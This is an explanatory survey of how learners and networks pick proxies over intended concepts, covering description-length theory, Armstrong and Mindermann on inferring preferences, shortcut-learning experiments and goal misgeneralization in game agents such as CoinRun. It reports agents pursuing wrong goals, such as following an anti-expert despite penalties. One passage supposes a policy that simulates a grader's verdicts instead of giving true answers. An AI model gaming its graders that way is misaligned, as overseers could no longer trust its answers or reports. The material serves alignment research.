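Choosing the model with the fewest total bits is a form of Bayes' rule. The model bits are −log₂ of the prior, and the data bits are −log₂ of the likelihood. The model with the fewest total bits is therefore also the most probable given the data, under a prior of 2^−L(p), where L(p) is the length of model p in bits.

Suppose a proxy takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.05 excess bits per example, while the intended concept takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs no excess bits. The proxy's description is 900 bits shorter, but each example reduces that advantage by 0.05 bits, so the total lengths are equal at N = 900 ÷ 0.05 = 18,000 examples.

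| Training examples | Proxy with exceptions | Intended concept | Proxy without exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 bits | 1,000 bits | 100 bits |
| 18,000 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 100 bits |
| 100,000 | 5,100 bits | 1,000 bits | 100 bits |

A proxy that gave the wrong label about once in 180 examples would have an excess of 0.05 bits. The learner would therefore encounter about 100 exceptions before switching. If exceptions were ten times as common, the excess would be about 0.31 bits and the switch would come after roughly 2,900 examples. Adding distinguishing cases thus brings about the switch with much less data than collecting more examples of the same kind.

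The last column shows a proxy that fits the examples perfectly, as the parcel robot's proxies do. Its description length stays at 100 bits however many examples there are, so the learner never switches away from it.

### The coloured-digit test

Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits. A small network had to tell whether each digit was at least 5. The researchers coloured each digit red or green. In three quarters of the images, one colour went with high digits and the other with low ones, and in the rest the colours were reversed. Colour was easier to learn than the digit's shape, but it was an unreliable proxy, whereas shape always gave the right label.

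To predict the switch, they needed each concept's description length. They estimated it by training fresh networks on data in which only one feature was informative and adding up the excess error the networks made while learning it. "Simple" in this test therefore means "quick for this kind of network to learn". They then trained other networks on the full images with different amounts of data and checked which feature each one used.

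The networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to shape when they had more, as predicted. They also switched sooner when the experimenters made colour less reliable. Across all the settings tested, including the one described next, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. In the theory the switch is abrupt, but the networks switched gradually, because a real network can rely partly on both features at once.

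In the other setting, more data led the networks to a worse strategy. The experimenters reversed the colours in half of the images, so that colour alone could not predict the label, and gave 15% of the images the wrong label. They also added a pattern to the last column of pixels, using 50 patterns for images with normal colours and another 50 for images with reversed colours. A network that memorized all 100 could use them to interpret the colour and so predict every label, including the wrong ones. The networks used the digit's shape when they had a moderate amount of data, but switched to the patterns when they had more. The patterns would not help on images with unfamiliar ones. Enlarging the set of patterns delayed the switch.

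So simplicity can protect the intended concept as well as undermine it. Marty and colleagues describe a learner that uses the intended concept only when it has a moderate amount of data. With too little data it uses a crude proxy, and with too much it uses an elaborate one. Graders with predictable blind spots would produce the same pattern. Suppose that a policy of giving true answers takes 1,000 bits to describe, plus 0.05 bits per example to correct its mispredictions of the grader's verdicts, while a policy of simulating the grader takes 6,000 bits and mispredicts nothing. Giving true answers then has the shorter total description for the first 100,000 examples, and simulating the grader has the shorter one after that.

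The test is good evidence for the trade-off, because the predicted switching points came from separate training runs. But the networks had only two hidden layers, since estimating description lengths means training many networks from scratch. The method also requires a list of the candidate concepts and a dataset that isolates each one, and developers usually have neither for a large model. Earlier training also changes which concepts are easy to learn. Marty and colleagues expect it to make complex intended concepts easier to learn, but it could just as well do that for an elaborate proxy.

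### Planners and rewards

None of this is a reason to think the simplest goal is the intended one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the simplest goal often won't be the intended one for people who make systematic mistakes.

The proofs about watching an expert all assumed the observer knew how the expert turned goals into actions, either perfectly or with a known kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person by a *planner* p and a reward function R. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, p(R) = π, and includes all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer who knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, still has to work out which p and R produced it.

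Any reward function R is compatible with a person's policy π, because there is always at least one planner that produces π from R, namely the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. More observation can't narrow the choice of reward function, because the observer already knows everything the person would do.

Suppose a woman brings her parcels in whenever it rains, except when she is on the phone. Most people would say that she wants dry parcels and that phone calls distract her. At least four other combinations of a goal and a way of acting on it fit her behaviour exactly.

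| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but distracted by the phone | Positive for dry parcels | She wants dry parcels and sometimes forgets |
| Indifferent: produces her behaviour from any reward function | Always 0 | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
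| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She does what she least wants at every step |
| Reverse of the sensible planner | Negative for dry parcels | She wants wet parcels and succeeds only when she is on the phone |

The middle three are *degenerate* pairs, which exist for every policy. The last is the *reversed* pair. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so the two minus signs cancel and −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

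A robot that picks the wrong pair could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. For example, if the best policy earns 100 under R and the worst earns 0, a policy that earns v has a regret of 100 − v. If the true reward function is −R, the policy that earned 0 under R is the best, and the policy that earned v has a regret of v. The two regrets add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more.

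A prior that favours simple pairs might be expected to get rid of the strange ones. The argument that it doesn't has three steps:

1. Take the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Running its planner on its reward function produces π, and the instruction to do so is short.
2. Given π, a few more instructions produce each degenerate pair. For example, the indifferent planner is "output π" and its reward function is "output 0".
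3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most a small constant c more complex than the simplest pair of all.

The reversed pair only adds minus signs to the original, so its complexity is within c of the original's. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't change the result for the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

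The same problem affects rewards that people give. Scoring an answer is an action, so a grader's scores are part of the grader's policy. An engineer who passes code with subtle bugs may want correct code and miss the bugs, or may want code that looks correct and judge its appearance perfectly. Both readings fit the same scores, so choosing between them requires a view about which scores are mistakes.

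### How much depends on a "reasonable" language

The argument can't hold in every language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that someone could design a language in which the program "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a very long program. They therefore call a language "reasonable" if the conversions between pairs add at most c bits, for some c that seems intuitively small.

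This requirement is weak for the reversed pair, since all ordinary programming languages can put a minus sign in front of an expression. A language that needed much more code to express the reversal would have a preference for human-looking goals built into it, and its designer would have needed to know which goals those were.

The size of c still matters. If the prior probability halves with each extra bit, a ten-bit difference makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as another. One NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper objected that c might be large and asked for an upper bound. The same reviewer thought the no-free-lunch part added little to the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, but considered the result about simplicity new and important. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims with few facts to support them, and noted that it included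 no experiment with people.

The weaker half of the argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that the true pair is much *more* complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Opinions about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and a person may change their mind, so choosing one opinion adds information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

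These points show that the true pair is complicated, but so are the degenerate pairs. Each degenerate pair contains the whole policy, which a program has to generate somehow. If people's behaviour comes from goals and flawed planning, the shortest program for it might work by simulating both. The degenerate pairs would then consist of the true pair plus a little extra, so the true pair would be the simplest. Nobody has shown whether this is so. Either way, the true pair and the degenerate pairs might differ in complexity by only a few bits, and more observation would never widen that gap.

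One could raise a similar doubt about physics, where a bare list of everything that happens competes with a set of laws and starting conditions. But someone who only wants predictions can use any account that predicts correctly. The pairs that fit the householder all predict the same behaviour but differ on whether a robot should keep her parcels dry.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

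People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because the assumptions concern which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. Examples include the assumption by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a designer is "fallible but competent", and assumptions about how a teacher picks examples. A competent householder who wanted wet parcels would leave them outside, so even a modest assumption of competence rules out the reversed pair.

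Looking inside the person's decision process might also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely pair of tens would beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want Bob, have judged from his manner that he will win, and hope to flatter him. Her action is the same in both cases, but the reasoning behind it differs. An observer who could see that reasoning could tell the two motives apart only if they knew what its parts represented, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

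### The missing theorem about simple models

A more general defence of Occam's razor in machine learning is that simple models work well on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) examine this defence in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* and find that an important step has no proof.

The classical theorems are about classes of models. The *capacity* of a class is, roughly, how flexibly its members can fit any set of labels. If the capacity is finite and there are enough training examples, then with high probability every model in the class will have about the same error rate on new examples as in training. If the capacity is infinite, there is no such guarantee. The guarantee doesn't depend on how simple the individual models are. For example, the curves y = sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, but the class has infinite capacity. A small class would have the guarantee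 even if all its models were complicated.

Modern networks don't fit this theory. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the images in a standard dataset random labels, and ordinary networks learned them almost perfectly. A class that can fit random labels has too much capacity for the guarantee to be useful. Yet when trained on the real labels, the same networks fit the training data closely and also did well on new images, a phenomenon known as *benign interpolation*.

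A common explanation of generalization is that training selects a simple model from the many that fit the data, and that simple models do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training favors some models over others, but they know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to its success on new data. They doubt there will be one, because a model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. The closest results are guarantees for networks that compress well. Some of these give useful numbers for real networks, but only when the models that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. Sterkenburg makes the related point in *Solomonoff induction* that Solomonoff's predictors are distinctive because they are universally reliable, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds.

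Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to fill the gap. The world might be simple, but this is a strong assumption, and using the success of machine learning as evidence for it would be circular, since the assumption is meant to explain that success. The way people collect and sort observations might produce simple datasets. Or a preference for simplicity might suit only some subjects. Photographs, for instance, have statistical regularities that networks are good at exploiting. The last approach looks the most promising, but it would replace a general principle with separate findings about each subject.

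Even a complete proof would not be enough to identify the intended goal behind an ambiguous reward. The classical theorems and the puzzle about networks concern new examples from the same source as the training data, and on those examples a proxy such as "on something red" does as well as the intended goal, "on the mat".

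## Experiments on which features classifiers learn

To find out which of two concepts a network learns, experimenters train it on data that fit both. Most of this work uses *classifiers*, networks that sort inputs into categories. A *feature* is a property of the input that a network could use, such as colour or shape. Suppose every circle in the training pictures is red and every square is blue. The experimenters train a network to tell circles from squares, then show it a distinguishing case, such as a blue circle. If it answers "square", it has learned to use colour. They can also shuffle one feature among the test pictures, so that it no longer matches the label, and measure how much accuracy falls.

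Classifiers matter for ambiguous rewards because many systems get their rewards from one. A *reward model* is a network that developers train to predict human judgements and then use to score another system's behaviour. It is a classifier if it predicts which of two answers a person will prefer, and a *regressor* if it predicts a number, such as a mark out of ten. If people mostly preferred answers that were both accurate and long, the reward model could learn to reward length.

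Classifiers are only loosely comparable to agents. A classifier receives a label for every training example regardless of its prediction, while an agent sees rewards only for the actions it tries, so its early behaviour affects what it can learn later. An agent may also pursue a proxy through a long series of actions, whereas a classifier that relies on one only mislabels inputs. Finding out whether an agent in a maze goes by shape or colour therefore requires experiments on agents.

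### Easy features against reliable ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used pictures of objects with ten possible shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They froze two standard image networks and trained a *decoder*, a single linear layer, to predict each feature from a network's internal activity. Even with untrained networks, the decoders did much better than chance, predicting colour most accurately, then shape, then texture.

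The networks then learned a task in which two features each predicted the label perfectly. When the features were shape and colour, a decoder could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than it had been before training. When the features were shape and texture, shape was easier to decode. In both cases, training strengthened the feature that was easier to decode at the start.

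A second experiment made the easier feature less reliable. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. The first half contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the digits could extract. The second half contained a hard one that no weighted sum could extract, because it depended on whether certain digits differed. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the experimenters varied how often the easy one did. The network relied on the hard feature when the easy one predicted the label poorly, but it already relied more on the easy feature when that feature matched the label 80% of the time, even though the hard one would have been more accurate. The switching point may differ in other settings, since this was a small network with 256 training examples.

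### Networks that ignore a feature completely

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found a more extreme preference. They defined a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as that feature allows. The boundary needs one piece if a single point separates the positive examples from the negative ones, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

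One of their datasets had one simple, one-piece feature and 49 complex, four-piece features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled all 49 complex features, and the networks still ranked every positive example above every negative one. When they shuffled the simple feature instead, performance fell to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Yet when the experimenters removed the simple feature from the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

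They repeated the test with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. A zero always appeared above a car and a one above a truck. Four modern image networks used only the digits, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs.

Shuffling the photographs did not lower the networks' confidence either. An agent that ignored a feature in this way could not report an ambiguity to its designer, because it would not detect that the two features disagreed. Pooling several networks' answers did not help, because they all ignored the same features.

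*Gradient starvation*, developed by Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues in 2021, is one explanation for why a classifier can learn one simple feature and neglect others. Training changes a network in response to its remaining errors. With the usual error measure for classifiers, each example pushes on the network's output with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The push is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Once a simple feature has made the network confident about every example, the examples barely push it to learn a second feature.

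Starvation doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because networks can ignore complex features even when a simple one leaves enough errors to learn from. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues tested networks on data where a simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy and complex features could give 100%. The networks ignored the complex features. They got between 98% and almost 100% of the training examples right but only about 95% of new ones, so they had apparently memorized the training examples that didn't fit the simple feature.

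These datasets are artificial, and the researchers only conjectured that the result holds more widely. Marty and colleagues tested their description-length theory on coloured digits and found that networks gradually moved to the more complex feature as the amount of data increased. Networks can therefore neglect the more complex feature completely, but they don't always do so.

### A preference that exists before training

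Some of the preference for simplicity is present in a network before it sees any data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, measured it with *Boolean functions*, which give a yes or no answer to each combination of yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. The researchers gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To estimate a function's complexity K, they wrote out its 128 answers in a row and measured how well the string compressed. The probability of a function f fell roughly as

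P(f) ∝ 2^−K(f)

This has the same form as Solomonoff's prior, in which the probability of a function with complexity K falls roughly as 2^-K. The number of such functions grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects cancel and a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If all functions were equally probable, nearly every random network would compute a complex one.

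To test whether this preference affects learning, the researchers weakened it by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions were too numerous for this to offset. They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 combinations until every training answer was correct. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those 64 answers. On the other 64 combinations, the network with the weaker preference made many more mistakes than the other when the true function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex.

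In these experiments, the chance that training produced a function of a given complexity was close to what Bayes' rule predicted from the random-weight probabilities. This supports reading a network's prior as how often different training runs settle on each consistent explanation, at least in a system this small. A stronger preference for simplicity improved accuracy overall, but the network with that preference usually learned a function simpler than the true one.

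### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) directly varied what makes a feature easy to learn, which the experimenters working on colour, shape and bands took as given. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They call a feature a *shortcut* if it is more available but less predictive than the *core* feature. The shortcut corresponds to a proxy and the core feature to the intended concept. They objected that the measure of a feature's "strength" in Pezeshki's theory mixes predictivity with availability.

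Their procedure creates each example in four steps:

1. Choose a label y, either +1 or −1.
2. For each feature, draw a number z from a bell curve with variance 1, centred on y × μ. The larger μ is, the more often the sign of z matches the label. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%.
3. Multiply each number by an *amplification* α and place the result along a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Each feature has its own direction.
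4. Add the two results to get the network's input.

Amplification stands for properties such as repetition or size in a picture. The experimenters can also make a feature less available by *nesting* it, which means passing it through layers of a random network before the last step. The classifier then has to undo those layers to recover the feature.

To see which feature a trained network uses, they test it on a grid of 900 points that covers every combination of the two features, including those where they disagree. Its reliance on the shortcut is

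reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| )

Here n is the number of test points, z_s and z_c are the values of the shortcut and core features, and ŷ is 1 if the network predicts the positive label and 0 otherwise. A network that uses only the shortcut scores 1, and one that uses only the core feature scores −1.

Some reliance on the shortcut can be correct, because it does carry information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the reliance of the statistically best classifier:

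shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier

If both features are equally predictive, the best classifier gives them equal weight and has a reliance of 0. In that case, a network that follows the shortcut in three quarters of the cases where the two features disagree has a bias of 0.5. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85% and the core feature's is 90%, the best classifier in the main set-up gives the shortcut about 40% as much weight as the core feature.

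When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Linear networks, which can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, had relatively little bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Nesting the core feature also made networks rely more on the shortcut.

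Size had the same effect in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label, and varied the circle's size. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, a standard image network relied too much on the circle, even when it was less predictive than the square.

The experimenters then used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The networks had to identify the kind of bird, which predicted the label 99% of the time. They used the background more than its ability to predict the label justified. The networks relied more on the bird when the experimenters enlarged it, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. The experimenters trained at least 500 networks for each type of change. Similar changes also affected a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs,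 although pretraining reduced the problem.

### What the neural tangent kernel adds

When training improves a network's answer to one picture, its answers to other pictures change too. The *neural tangent kernel* records how strongly each pair of inputs is linked in this way. Certain patterns of answers across the dataset are self-reinforcing, because improving any part of the pattern improves the rest. These patterns are the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, and each has an *eigenvalue* λ that sets how fast the network learns it. In a very wide network the kernel hardly changes during training, and if the error measure is squared error, the fraction of a pattern's error that remains at time t is

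e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network will have removed 99% of the error in the first pattern when it has removed only 37% of the error in the second.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to analyse a network with one hidden layer. They proved that amplifying a feature does not bias a linear network towards it. In a network with ReLU units, which are common nonlinear units that replace negative values with zero, the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ has more influence. A core feature with 90% predictivity has a μ of 1.28 and a shortcut with 80% has a μ of 0.84, so the shortcut has more influence once its amplification is more than about 1.5 times the core feature's. The proof assumes a very wide network and examples that vary little within each class, and it uses an approximation of the ReLU kernel.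 It gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which may be tiny near the threshold.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) studied features that become shortcuts because most training examples contain them. In one version of Waterbirds, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water. Lim and colleagues modelled such data as groups of different sizes and proved that in a linear network the patterns associated with large groups have large eigenvalues. The network therefore learns the shortcut first.

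The shortcut can also keep its influence after training has finished. Suppose that the groups' centres lie in perpendicular directions. If a group makes up a share π of the data, its centre is at distance m from the origin, and v is the average variance within groups, the size of the weight that the trained network gives to the group's direction is

weight = πm ÷ (v + πm²)

The table applies the formula to one group with 95% of the examples and another with 5%, both with m = 1.

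| Variance within groups | Weight for the 95% group | Weight for the 5% group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

The size of the groups hardly matters if the examples within each group are nearly identical, but the large group dominates if they vary a lot.

This result is compatible with the finding that linear networks are relatively unbiased, because the two papers measure different things. Lim and colleagues derive their weights from the best linear fit to the data, and that fit itself favours the large group. Hermann and colleagues count as bias only the reliance on a feature that goes beyond the best classifier's. A network can thus acquire a proxy because the training data support it, without any flaw in how it learns.

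Another theory is that networks learn shortcuts because the usual error measure keeps rewarding them for becoming more confident after their answers are already correct. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a penalty on large outputs to limit this. Lim and colleagues proved that as the penalty becomes very strong, a linear network approaches the solution it would reach under squared error. That solution still favours the shortcut, so growing confidence is not the only cause.

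They also estimated a labelling's availability by measuring how closely it matches the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. On Waterbirds and a dataset of celebrity faces, the shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the researchers found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions. They acknowledge that the theory covers linear networks on idealized data, and that the measure can miss a shortcut if a stronger one is present. A large distance m raises a group's eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so the patterns a network learns fastest do not always influence it most in the end.

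### Training as a game between examples

A fixed kernel cannot describe a network that changes which features it relies on during training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) model this change as a game. They assume that one part of the network handles the core feature and another handles the shortcut. Each training example is a player, and its strategy is the part of the network that it mainly strengthens. Its payoff is the resulting drop in the error on that example. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

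The outcome depends on how many examples the network uses for each update. Under the model's assumptions, if every update uses the whole dataset, all the examples end up strengthening the shortcut, because an example that switches to the core feature gains little while most of the others still strengthen the shortcut. If each update uses a small random batch, examples that strengthen the core feature will sometimes be in the majority and gain more, and the core feature eventually becomes dominant.

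Li and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on coloured digits, where colour matched the label 90% of the time. Training on the whole dataset at once gave 97.10% accuracy on new images, and training in batches of 128 gave 98.06%. The difference is small, and the new images had the same mix of colours as the training set. In a more direct test, smaller batches reduced the networks' reliance on colour.

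Small batches do not reliably solve the problem, however. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also trained in batches and searched over batch sizes, but their networks still ignored the complex features. Li and colleagues found some support for the assumption of separate parts. Three of the 32 neurons in their network's last hidden layer were enough to identify the digit category, and a fourth was enough to identify the colour. But they tested only one simple task and leave open whether the theory extends beyond learning from labelled examples.

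### Simplicity and salience

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier researchers relied on partly artificial datasets because they lacked a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Without such a definition, it is hard to tell whether "simple" and "salient" refer to the same property.

In the data, simplicity describes the rule that connects a feature to the label, while salience describes how prominent the feature is in the input. Researchers have varied each without the other. In the main experiments by Hermann and colleagues, both features were connected to the label by equally simple rules, and amplification still changed which one the network used. In the Boolean experiments, every input was a zero or a one, so none stood out, but networks still favoured simple functions.

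Inside a network, simplicity and salience are harder to separate, because both make a feature quicker to learn. Researchers can measure ease of learning by decoding a feature from an untrained network, comparing it with the kernel's main patterns, or adding up the errors a network makes while learning it, but these methods don't separate the two causes. Nesting affects both properties, since it hides a feature and complicates the rule needed to recover it. Simplicity and salience are therefore best treated as two causes with a similar effect. Designers usually have more control over salience. They can enlarge a bird or grey out a background, but these changes don't make a complicated intended concept simpler.

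Both properties also depend on the learner and its training data. The networks that Hermann and Lampinen trained favoured shape over texture. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rely mainly on texture, while people classify solid objects by shape. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkled. A designer who checks the training pictures by eye could easily overlook the feature that is simplest for the network to use.

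## Experiments on which goal game-playing agents learn

Researchers test agents much as they test classifiers, by training an agent in a game whose rewards fit two goals, then changing the game so that the goals require different behaviour. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations that an agent can keep its skills in the changed game but use them for the wrong goal. The paper called this an "objective robustness failure", and a later version adopted Rohin Shah's term, goal misgeneralization.

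### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The agent's character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. A level ends if the character touches an obstacle or after 1,000 steps. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The rewards therefore fit two goals equally well, getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end.

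Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, and it learned to collect the coin reliably. They then put the coin in random places that the character could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it often missed the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

The agent did pick up some coins on the way, which makes success rates easy to misread. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* test on 50,000 new levels while developing a remedy called ACE. The standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, but a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters could explain the difference. These rates are not comparable with those of Koch and colleagues, who used a different baseline. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall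 indefinitely while the coin lay in view behind it.

Shah and colleagues tested this more directly by making the coin invisible. An agent with the usual training earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin. Friedl and colleagues later proved that training with ambiguous rewards may produce such an agent, as it sometimes does in CoinRun.

### Training levels with a moved coin

Koch and colleagues also trained agents in versions of the game that placed the coin at random 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often the coin was placed at random in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. Even 2% random placement cut this failure to roughly a third of its original frequency. Shah and colleagues, using a different training algorithm, placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. Their agents also collected coins in the other four fifths,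 where no coin had appeared during training.

To tell the two goals apart, an ideal Bayesian learner would need only one level in which the coin and the end of the level were clearly separated. Network training instead depends on average reward, which falls very little if the agent ignores a coin that rarely moves. If the coin moves in 2% of levels and an agent that always heads right still collects more than half of the moved coins, the agent loses less than 1% of the available reward. This small loss was enough to change what the agents learned. One reason may be that an agent that misses the coin can stay in the level until the 1,000-step limit, so such levels make up more than 2% of its experience. Minimax-regret training makes use of rare cases that distinguish the goals by searching for them.

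### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent's two main parts are an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge the actor's choices. In the later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

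They then made the end wall permeable. The actor passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The same rewards had produced two proxies, "move right" in the actor and "reach the wall" in the critic, so correcting the critic might not be enough to correct the agent's behaviour.

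### Mazes, keys and chests

Koch and colleagues found a similar failure in a maze where a piece of cheese always lay in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They suggest that the agents in both games learned to seek a position rather than the object because the actions are simpler: an agent can mostly keep moving in the same direction.

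In a second maze task, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on position. In the test, it could choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner, it almost always went to the star, so it relied more on colour than on shape. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek yellow objects or gems.

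In the keys-and-chests task, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each opening used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It occasionally got stuck trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the intended goal of opening chests, and Koch and colleagues think the agent may have learned it because keys turn up more often than rewards do.

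### Conditions for goal misgeneralization

Koch and colleagues list three conditions that they consider necessary:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the agent to acquire skills that work elsewhere. Otherwise, it may memorize a sequence of moves and simply fail in a new situation.
2. Some proxy approximately tracks the true reward in training.
3. The proxy and the true reward come apart in the new situation.

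Almost any realistic task meets the first two conditions. Whether the agent learns the proxy then depends mostly on its inductive biases. It is more likely to learn a proxy that is simpler than the true reward, that comes up more often, or that is easy to predict when the true reward is hard to compute. A larger network may be less affected by the last factor, because it can model a complicated reward better. Koch and colleagues took these factors from earlier theoretical work and did not vary them one at a time in their games.

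They compare the problem to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who pursue food, friendship and love. A taste for high-calorie food was useful to people's ancestors but now often leads to obesity.

Whether varied training risks teaching the wrong goal depends on what varies. CoinRun's 100,000 training levels had obstacles in many arrangements, which taught the agent to get past them. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so training did not separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

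### Following a bad guide

The most harmful failure in these games came from an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. Shah and colleagues describe a three-dimensional world with obstacles and five coloured spheres, which the agent had to visit in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for a correct sphere and lost reward for an incorrect one. In training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order and then disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the order, although it received no explicit reward for following.

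Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy. The agent's input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. But the expert had always been right during training, so the agent had never had to stop following it after a penalty. The agent was also trained to predict the expert's position, which may have made it pay more attention to the expert.

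A less competent agent would have scored higher. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing or moves at random in this world usually scores 0 or 1, whereas the agent that followed the anti-expert got a large negative score.

Another game from Shah and colleagues shows that an agent can learn a proxy even when the rewards contain enough information to rule it out. Apples earned a reward, monsters caused a penalty, and shields protected the agent but earned nothing. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible, and an agent that always favoured them would still have scored well. When the trained agent was run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of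 100 steps behaved correctly, having experienced the period without monsters.

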